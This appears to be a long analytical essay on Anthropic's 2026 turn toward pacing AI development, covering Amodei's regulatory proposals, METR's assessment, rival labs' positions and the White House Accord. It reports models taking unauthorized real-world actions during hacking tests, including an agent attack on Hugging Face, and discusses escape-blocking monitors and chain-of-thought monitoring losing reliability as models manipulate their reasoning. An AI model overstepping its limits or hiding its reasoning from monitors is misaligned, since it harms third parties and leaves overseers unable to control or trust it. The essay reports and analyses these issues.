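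A better objection is that wanting a pause differs from wanting to be able to pause. Someone who expects disaster on the present course will find the option to pause a poor substitute for pausing. But someone who expects AI to go well with reasonable precautions can consistently oppose a pause now and still want the option, since having it is a reasonable precaution. The reader who made this argument also acknowledged that if the signs of danger come too late, a pause may no longer be possible.

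ControlAI was right that the essay doesn't call for a pause. Its charge of vagueness is less convincing. Favaro and Clark's offer is weak, but they say fairly precisely what a credible pause would require and when Anthropic would expect to join. The tobacco comparison doesn't fit well either, because by ControlAI's own account those companies spent decades obscuring harm they knew about, whereas Anthropic had just published internal figures that made its work look more dangerous. Still, Fortune's readers read that Anthropic wanted a pause while CNN's viewers heard that it would keep building, and Anthropic could benefit from that confusion even if it didn't plan it.

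ControlAI also made predictions. It expected Amodei to speak out less against a pause, and the companies' actions to change very little.

### A government power to block models

Amodei published his own proposals later that June. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that transparency laws are no longer enough and that governments should regulate frontier AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Before a company could release a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a qualified outsider would test it for four dangers:

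- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated research that could make the other three worse

The outside tester could be a public agency or a private firm that the government licenses and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter the release. Amodei limited this power to the four dangers and wanted safeguards against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report serious incidents.

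This reversed an important part of Anthropic's position on SB 1047, California's 2024 bill, when the company opposed allowing enforcement before harm was imminent. Amodei says he changed his position because the evidence changed. In 2023 and 2024, he argues, nobody could say exactly what form the dangers would take, so rules written then might have wasted effort and missed the worst risks. He says this happened with the Responsible Scaling Policy, where requirements that hardly matter can end up taking up 95% of compliance work. He considered the danger established after Claude Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026, proved very good at finding flaws in software.

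That is a reasonable account of why he moved when he did. It also fits his Senate testimony of July 2023, when he asked for mandatory standards. With the June proposal, he returned to roughly that position after two years in which Anthropic argued for less.

A halt advocate would see a serious gap in the proposal. The government could stop a release, but the company could still train the model and use it internally, which is where self-improvement would happen. Amodei acknowledged that AI may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and would then need harsher rules, but he didn't want to "get ahead of ourselves" by proposing them yet.

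### The employees' letter and the summer's incidents

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, Pacing the Frontier. The Next Web reported that it asked Washington for a way to slow AI and had 1,134 signatories at launch. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324, including Amodei, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the request but noted that it was for mechanisms to use later, and that nobody was asking for a change of speed now. In that respect the letter repeats what Favaro and Clark wrote in June, and Amodei could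 sign it without changing anything Anthropic did.

During tests of their hacking abilities, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorized actions in the real world, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were working without their usual safeguards, as the tests required. Anthropic responded by pausing some of its training and some product development, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and assigned security work to researchers who normally train new models. Teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old jobs. Fortune (2026) adds that the transfers had begun in April, that Anthropic blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and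 that it built a monitor to block any attempt by a model to escape its test environment.

These interruptions were real but partial and temporary, and they happened before Amodei called for pacing. Axios summed up both companies' responses by writing that "neither is stopping."

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in early September with a long public post. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He urged other researchers to consider whether to stay quiet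 or call for different conditions.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from exaggerating how powerful its technology was, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about the future because people under pressure to race cut corners. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped the company justify pushing ahead.

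Two people who stayed at Anthropic supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger leads the company's alignment science work and had once defended the Responsible Scaling Policy as the right way to do pauses. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

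Their statements cast doubt on Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks very small. Anthropic's own head of alignment science was saying that the company didn't know how to make a superintelligence safe. Amodei could answer that the necessary methods will come with time and care.

### Pacing as company policy

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, at most five days after Coxon's post. He cites the Hugging Face attack and the speed of AI progress since the summer as his reasons. He doesn't list Coxon's resignation among them, and he may well have been drafting the essay before Coxon quit.

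Amodei defines pacing as making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. He expects that progress "will still seem fast". He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors, continuing access close to that of its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.
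2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some forms of cooperation would raise legal problems, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately and on its own. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. He calls them essential to any pacing agreement because without them nobody could tell whether a company was complying. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators. The other two steps depend on people outside the company, and Amodei says some parts of the plan may be much harder to achieve than others.

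Slowing down was now Anthropic's policy, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had long resisted it. ControlAI quotes Amodei as once calling a pause the "most extreme" version of an "extreme position" and "the opposite" of Anthropic's policy. In 2023 his middle position included no general limit on speed. He still does not support a pause, but his middle position now includes a general slowdown, which he still considered untenable in January 2026.

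### Five principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei outlines a federal law with five elements. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The other two elements would limit speed by restricting self-improvement and pacing development as a whole.

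The government could now block not only commercial releases but also "internal frontier training/deployments", a phrase Lifland quotes, which closes the gap in the June proposal. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative procedure so that officials can't make them secretly or arbitrarily. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor, but he would still prefer that the government make them rather than the companies.

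Amodei proposes a waiting period to restrict AI self-improvement. A company that had trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and an agency could lengthen the period substantially. He sees no harm in using AI to write code that filters data or to make chips work more efficiently, as companies have done for years. But he thinks full recursive self-improvement, without human involvement or understanding, would be dangerous for any company to pursue.

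To pace development as a whole, Amodei favours stopping the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei's proposal closely resembles the rule that Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February, except that the government would enforce it on everyone. Hubinger had hoped for roughly this in 2023.

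Amodei also rejects two favours that a company seeking protection from regulation might have asked for. Mowshowitz, who strongly agrees with him on both, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go beyond the federal law in most areas, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Samin says, without citing a source, that Clark urged a congressman in 2024 to override state AI laws. If that is right, Anthropic's position on state laws has also changed a lot.

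In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports two voluntary measures alongside the proposals. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable models. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

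The delay runs from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei writes that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, and needed the time to reach that standard. He says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. So Anthropic did roughly what its old policy would have required, which was to hold off training until the safeguards were ready. But it chose the standard and the date itself, and nothing obliges it to do the same for the next model.

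### What became of each demand

The table compares the main demands of Anthropic's critics with what the company had done or proposed by early December 2026.

| Demand | Anthropic's response | Result | Voluntary or binding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop training more capable models | It paused some training after the summer's incidents and delayed one pretraining run, but rejects a general stop | Refused | The interruptions were voluntary |
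| An international ban or pause | Amodei opposes a ban on superintelligence; the company expects to join a pause if others verifiably do | Ban refused, pause postponed | Neither |
| Outside inspection | It works with embedded evaluators and wants a law requiring every frontier company to admit them | Adopted | Voluntary |
| Limits on self-improvement | It will try a 14-day waiting period and proposes 60 to 90 days by law | Adopted in weaker form | Voluntary |
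| Binding law | It supports mandatory testing and a government power to block training and release | Adopted as a proposal | Not yet binding, though state transparency laws are |

Anthropic has met reformists' demands more fully than those of other critics. Halt advocates most want a long stop to development, and Anthropic has adopted nothing that would bring one about. A company might make these choices because it wants to satisfy critics while giving up as little as possible, or because its leaders agree with the reformists and think the halt advocates are wrong.

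Everything Anthropic has done to slow down is voluntary, and until Congress acts, it can end the 14-day trial whenever it likes. Amodei said in June that companies can change voluntary frameworks much more easily than legislatures can change laws. He meant this as a reason for caution about legislation, but in February the same flexibility had let Anthropic abandon its promise to pause. His November proposals would take that freedom away from Anthropic and everyone else, which is probably the best evidence that he doesn't want to rely on voluntary measures forever.

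The government has already shown that it can interrupt a company's business. Before the employees' letter appeared, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune. The suspension stopped people from using the models but had no direct effect on how fast Anthropic could develop new ones.

### How much time the measures buy

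The AI Futures Project has used its model to estimate how much Amodei's measures would delay two milestones: AI that matches the best human researchers at AI research and can fully automate it, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives the model's median results.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
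| A 60 to 90 day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, if kept up | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He puts the effect of the six-week pretraining delay on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at a median of 2 to 3 days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

The 14-day wait applies to each new model, and each time it keeps Anthropic's best model out of the research that would produce a better one. The six-week delay affects only one pretraining run. In the meantime, Anthropic's researchers continue their experiments with the models they already have and can use what they learn in the run when it starts, so most of the six weeks is not lost.

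The estimates for the waiting periods depend on some generous assumptions. Lifland supposes that the 60 to 90 day rule takes effect in January 2027, much sooner than Congress is likely to pass it, and that it covers every small improvement in a model. Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. For the 14-day version, Lifland assumes that developers keep it up the whole time AI is taking over AI research, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The medians also come from very wide ranges of possible outcomes, so they are most useful for comparing the measures and less reliable as forecasts of dates.

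Lifland welcomes the waiting period and would make it longer. He also sees some value in the 14-day trial as practice, since a company that has managed a short wait will know more about managing a long one.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, since a delay can use up a large part of a company's lead and still do very little to postpone the dangers. Accepting that loss is some evidence that Anthropic means what it says. Amodei justified the delay more as time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment than as a way to postpone dangerous capabilities. Six weeks of that work could be worthwhile even if the delay barely changes when powerful AI arrives.

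Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to other uses, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that such a public statement would invite a whistleblower if it were false. Embedded evaluators could resolve the question if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

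### METR's finding that progress had doubled

On 5 November, less than four weeks before Amodei announced the delay, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described Anthropic as speeding up. METR is the nonprofit whose framework Anthropic used for its first Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

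METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

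The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) set this finding against Amodei's call to slow down and reported that Anthropic did not immediately comment. Amodei had in effect already answered in September, when he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, at Anthropic as well as elsewhere, and gave this as his first reason for pacing. METR's figures also cover a year that was nearly over when he wrote, so they can't show that Anthropic ignored its own advice.

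The measures so far have done little to slow progress. A company improving its models at twice the old rate would have to stop for half the year to make only as much progress as it would have at the old rate. Even if Anthropic had stopped all research during the six-week delay, a year at the new speed would still have produced about 1.8 years' worth of progress at the old rate. Because research continued, the delay's effect is much smaller.

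ControlAI's June predictions have therefore been only partly right. It expected Amodei to go quiet about a pause, but he rejected one again in November. Anthropic also changed its actions more than ControlAI expected, by delaying a training run, trialling a waiting period and having outsiders work inside the company. ControlAI was right that Anthropic would keep trying to automate AI research.

METR's account also shows a difficulty with relying on outside inspectors. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, calling it "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation is plausible, since a detailed description of how Anthropic doubled its speed would help its rivals do the same, and people who want slower development should not welcome that. METR could still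 publish its main conclusions about risk and say where the redactions mattered. Readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but they would have learned far less from Anthropic alone.

In a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Amodei's proposed law would stop models that pass a threshold without adequate safeguards, so officials would have to settle such disagreements before they could block a model, probably with less access than METR had.

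## Other developers' versions of the middle, and attacks from those who want speed

Several of Anthropic's competitors also present their policies as moderate, but they disagree about what the extremes are. Amodei defines the extremes mostly by speed. OpenAI's leaders worry more about who will hold the power that AI brings, and Microsoft's head of AI worries about which kinds of AI anyone should build.

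### OpenAI

On 8 June 2026, four days after Anthropic wrote about the option of a pause, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist published a plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They compare AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s and changed ordinary life as access spread. They don't mention doomers or accelerationists, or place OpenAI on a scale from slow to fast. They reject a future in which a few companies, governments or people hold most of the power. Their remedy is to give everyone as much AI as they need, which is also OpenAI's business. They also reject a future in which AI has automated everything, calling it unfulfilling and dangerous. These two dangers aren't opposite ends of a scale, so the plan isn't strictly middle positioning.

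Altman and Pachocki want an international organization that could coordinate the leading AI projects, "including slowing frontier development when needed". But OpenAI's first goal is still to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki argue that aligning AI is a hard research problem and that people will need AI's help to solve it. They expect that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out that in October 2025 the company had planned a fully autonomous researcher by the same date. That earlier goal resembles one of the things OpenAI now rejects.

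Pachocki (2026) was blunter that September in *An Alien Mind*, which calls the idea of racing ahead at all costs absurd and explains in technical detail why OpenAI can't safely do it. Nobody has a good theory of how a model will apply its training to unfamiliar situations. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that their training should have taught them. OpenAI therefore relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It avoids rewarding or punishing that reasoning in training, so the model has no incentive to hide bad intentions there.

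Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He concludes that confidence in safety has to limit how fast companies scale up their models. But he thinks the best argument for speed is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI.

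Pachocki recommends both steering AI research towards safety and coordinating to slow it down. He writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", and he hopes voluntary slowdowns become common until auditors, governments or international bodies can enforce shared safety standards. He does not mention an immediate halt. He says OpenAI concentrates on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he doesn't think greatly accelerating this research is the right collective choice. Amodei has described much the same conflict at Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted that Pachocki's essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day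 of their own.

### Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, comes closer to Anthropic's technique. In November 2025 he announced a team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. In his essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he rejects both "binaries of boom and doom" and talk of a race to human-level AI.

He defines his alternative by the kind of AI to build rather than the speed of building it. He wants systems that far outdo people at particular tasks, such as diagnosing illness or designing better batteries, but have limited freedom to act on their own. He rules out "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". If a general system could keep improving itself, he reasons, every company and government in the world would have to keep it contained and aligned forever, and he says he has met nobody with a reassuring account of how to do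 that. He thinks more specialized systems should be easier to control. He wants developers to prevent harm first and accelerate afterwards. Until someone can show how to contain superintelligence, he wants people to consider paths away from it as well as towards it.

This resembles the view of some people who want a ban on superintelligence but would happily speed up medical AI. Suleyman wouldn't describe himself as one of them, however. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) quotes him as saying of himself and his colleagues, "We are accelerationists." The same day, Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025) quoted him as saying that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". The statements are compatible if an accelerationist can accept limits, but the label describes him only loosely.

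His limits are also less clear than they seem. He told Axios that better performance would come from recursive self-improvement and that Microsoft was pursuing it too, "and we should". Yet he wrote in his essay that nobody knows how to contain autonomous systems that constantly improve. He acknowledged that deciding when to let AI learn on its own is difficult. Until Microsoft says when it would allow this, outsiders can't tell how much its middle position excludes. He also admitted that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, a competitive problem that Anthropic and OpenAI face too.

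### The endorsements of September 2026

Two of Amodei's rivals quickly backed his 12 September call to slow down. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman said he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

The agreement had little substance. Altman said he would commit to outside oversight similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and would have "more to share soon". Neither Altman's statement nor Musk's included a limit on speed. Amodei hadn't named a figure either, which made it easier to agree with him.

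OpenAI had its own reasons, though. Altman had said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up, and Pachocki's essay came out six days before Amodei's. The two companies seem to have reached similar conclusions from similar evidence, including the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out.

Some differences became clearer in December, when leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for limits on the same day. VandeHei and Allen reported that OpenAI's leaders wanted companies to prove that their safety measures work before building smarter systems, while Amodei's requests included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. Amodei has also asked for safety thresholds, so the two proposals overlap. But his waiting period would slow even a company with excellent safety measures, whereas OpenAI's rule would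 let a company continue at full speed if it could quickly prove that its measures work. Google DeepMind's request doesn't by itself show which extremes the company has in mind or what it would refuse to build.

### The White House Accord

Within a day, Donald Trump rejected the call to slow down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters, and he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that wouldn't happen. But his government had already begun a voluntary programme in early August to review the security of advanced models before release, though its terms were unclear.

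On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name he prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google's Sundar Pichai, Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. They agreed that companies building frontier models should have four layers of control:

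1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The table compares the accord with what Amodei had proposed seventeen days earlier.

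| Amodei's proposal | The accord, as Mascellino describes it |
| --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators with access close to employees' | Independent outside auditors or evaluators |
| Common safety standards, set with governments' help | Regular meetings of the companies to set standards |
| Limits on the speed of progress | No such limits |
| An agreement with authoritarian states, where anyone can verify it | No such agreement |

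The accord therefore includes much of the outside checking but none of the measures to slow AI development. It also creates no legal duties, though the signatories say it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*"

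Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as though little more were needed. Both men could accept the text because it leaves open whether to regulate AI. Amodei had argued in June that governments needed to regulate frontier AI, so he signed something weaker than he wanted. In return, his largest American competitors publicly accepted outside audits, which fits his theory that good practices spread. Sacks gained an agreement he could cite in response to calls for a law.

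The same day, midway through Altman's speech at an OpenAI event, the New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The report gave reason to doubt that self-policing would be enough. Altman also said that OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might be a real sacrifice, although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, according to Basu.

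### Huang's accusation and Sacks's charge

Huang offered his own version of the middle at the White House, saying that trust and innovation "are not in conflict" and that safety is how companies earn trust. Fifteen months earlier, he had accused Amodei of thinking that only Anthropic should build AI, and had said that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open. His argument implies that Anthropic's caution is a way of keeping others out. Amodei told Big Technology that the accusation was an "outrageous lie." He said he had never said anything of the kind and pointed to the race to the top.

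That answers the literal charge well, since a company trying to be the only developer wouldn't publish its safety methods for competitors to use. But it doesn't settle whether the rules Anthropic wants would burden other developers more than Anthropic.

Sacks made that complaint directly. In September 2026 he had said that Anthropic and OpenAI were free to slow down but should not expect the government to let them form a cartel. VandeHei and Allen report that after Amodei outlined a federal law on 30 November, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry controls its regulators, but in the AI debate it often means that a leading company is asking for rules its competitors will struggle to meet.

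The charge is partly right about the waiting period, which would let a leading company keep its lead but make it harder for that company to pull far ahead. Suppose Anthropic finishes a much stronger model 60 days before a rival does, and both have to wait 90 days before using their models to build the next ones. Anthropic could begin on day 90 and the rival on day 150, so the rule would leave Anthropic's 60-day lead unchanged. But it would also delay Anthropic from using its new model to pull further ahead, which is when being first would be most valuable.

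Amodei's refusal of favours on state laws and liability also counts against the charge. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei rejects an idea close to Sacks's own position, that liability alone is enough to make companies careful. None of this rules out a commercial motive. But a law can help Anthropic and still reduce the danger, so even proof of such a motive wouldn't settle whether legislators should pass it.

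Sacks's two statements together put Anthropic in an awkward position. It can slow down by itself and lose ground to competitors who don't. If it asks the government to slow everyone, he takes the request as evidence that it wants to control the market. A legislator who accepted both points would see voluntary safety measures as sensible and any binding limit on speed as extreme. The accord had defined the middle in roughly the same way in September.

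Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, described the choice in Washington as "Let 'er rip vs. hit the brakes", with Trump firmly in favour of speed. On that description, even a moderate slowdown counts as hitting the brakes. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that, by 24 September, the president's allies were trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". In January, Amodei had used the same word to separate himself from people he considered quasi-religious about AI risk. That distinction was of little use against opponents who objected to any worry about AI risk.

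### The dispute over human control

In November the argument moved from speed to how much authority people should ever hand to AI, a question on which Anthropic's competitors could claim the cautious position. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some of Anthropic's employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue from cases like self-driving cars that people should drive much less once statistics show that machines drive more safely. By the same reasoning, if AI can one day prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to give it control starts to look irrational or even unethical.

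Rival executives objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Meta and OpenAI are both trying to build extremely capable AI, so neither was proposing to stop. But on this subject they could present Anthropic as reckless and themselves as keeping humans in charge. Altman's view was at least consistent with what he and Pachocki had written in June.

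Mills supported the charge with several of Amodei's past remarks:

- In February 2026 he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI.
- That month he also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first.
- In November 2024 he imagined AI systems leading scientific research and giving orders to human researchers.
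- In a 2024 essay he suggested a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people, perhaps on the basis of human values.

A slide from several years ago, disclosed in a lawsuit, described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An old slide is weak evidence of what a company plans to do. Mills also reported that Amodei had said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI.

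Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling it "a terrible idea" to hand government to AI. The dispute had conflated this with letting AI do particular jobs, on which his view was "mixed". He thought that in many cases it was clearly desirable for AI to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program, because this would save many lives. He also thought some uses might have to slow down or stop so that people could adjust to losing jobs, and that companies might need limits on how independently AI builds its successors.

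This distinction fits some of his earlier remarks, such as the one about self-driving cars, which don't govern anybody. It fits less well with AI systems that direct scientists, and least well with AI systems that allocate an economy's resources, which is a large part of what governments do. He had raised the last of these as one possibility, not as a recommendation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his past remarks, so readers couldn't tell whether he had changed his mind about any of them.

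Amodei then accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". In the passage, which Mills (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he complained that they repeat slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without building their products any differently. The challenge is fair, since OpenAI is also automating its research. According to Constantin, Suleyman sided with Amodei against the slogans, even though Suleyman's own essay promises a "subordinate, controllable AI". But Amodei's complaint could apply to middle positioning in general, since a company can also call itself moderate about speed without doing anything differently.

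The view that Mills described is not limited to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, told Mills that it is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expects a handover welcomes it. Ball (2026) says in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that posts on the team's blog give their authors' opinions, not OpenAI's, so his essay on this "silent consensus" isn't company policy. Musk expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors", but he backs technology to connect human brains with computers so that people can keep up. Some executives told Mills privately that talk of handing over decisions was feeding a public backlash. The governor of Maryland, Wes Moore, had just argued from the Book of Genesis that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". An audience like Moore's considers a company moderate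 if it promises human control, however fast the company is moving.

### What attacks from both sides can show

On the day Axios published Sacks's charge, Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic from the opposite direction. He argued that by racing to superintelligence to lead the race to the top, Anthropic encourages its rivals to run both races. He wrote that this would not be worth it, because he considers even Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate". He added that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence the others from second place.

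Attacks from both Sacks and Mowshowitz don't show that a company has found about the right balance. Sacks would probably object to almost any binding limit on speed, and halt advocates object to almost any further training of more capable models. A law that barely slowed the companies could therefore provoke both sides, and so could one that slowed them for years. The attacks show only that Anthropic is somewhere in the wide space between its critics.

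The attacks are better evidence that Anthropic's position hurts the company. Amodei could have avoided much of the hostility from Trump's allies by talking less about danger and not asking for laws, and he had good reasons to want a quiet September because he was preparing the company for a stock market listing. This supports the view that he believes what he says about the risks. The harm was limited, though. *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how Amodei went from being the target of a smear campaign to having a private dinner with Trump, and it appeared only four days after the report about "doomerism". Hostility from accelerationists may even help Anthropic with legislators and recruits who want a careful company.

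The hostility a company attracts also depends on factors other than its policy. Altman and Musk had publicly agreed with Amodei about pacing, but Trump's allies chose Amodei as the face of doomerism.

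## What research on social movements and choice says about moderates and radicals

A company that describes itself as standing between two extremes may change how people see its own policy and the policies on either side. Research in two fields bears on this. Sociologists study what powerful opponents do with a movement's demands and how a movement's radicals affect its moderates. Consumer researchers study why people tend to choose the middle option.

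### Gamson's four outcomes

For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson examined 53 American groups that had challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. He recorded whether each group won recognition, meaning that its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of some set of people. He also recorded whether it won concessions, meaning that the people it spoke for gained at least some of what the group had asked for. The two results combine to give four possible outcomes.

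| | Concessions | No concessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition | Full response | Co-optation |
| No recognition | Preemption | Collapse |

Gamson counted 20 full responses, 22 collapses, 6 preemptions and 5 co-optations. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) describes later campaigns against companies that roughly fit the first three categories below. An old labour dispute fits the last.

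- **Full response:** Burger King said it wanted an open dialogue with the animal rights group PETA. Under PETA's guidance, it agreed to favour suppliers that kill chickens with gas.
- **Co-optation:** McDonald's worked with PETA on animal welfare for nine years, but they disagreed about how to slaughter chickens, and PETA ended the truce in 2009. On that issue it had recognition without the concession it wanted.
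- **Preemption:** American timber companies came under pressure from supporters of the Forest Stewardship Council, an independent certifier. They responded by setting up a rival scheme with their own standards.
- **Collapse:** The Pullman company refused to negotiate with the American Railway Union in 1894. Federal troops helped break the strike, and the union soon fell apart.

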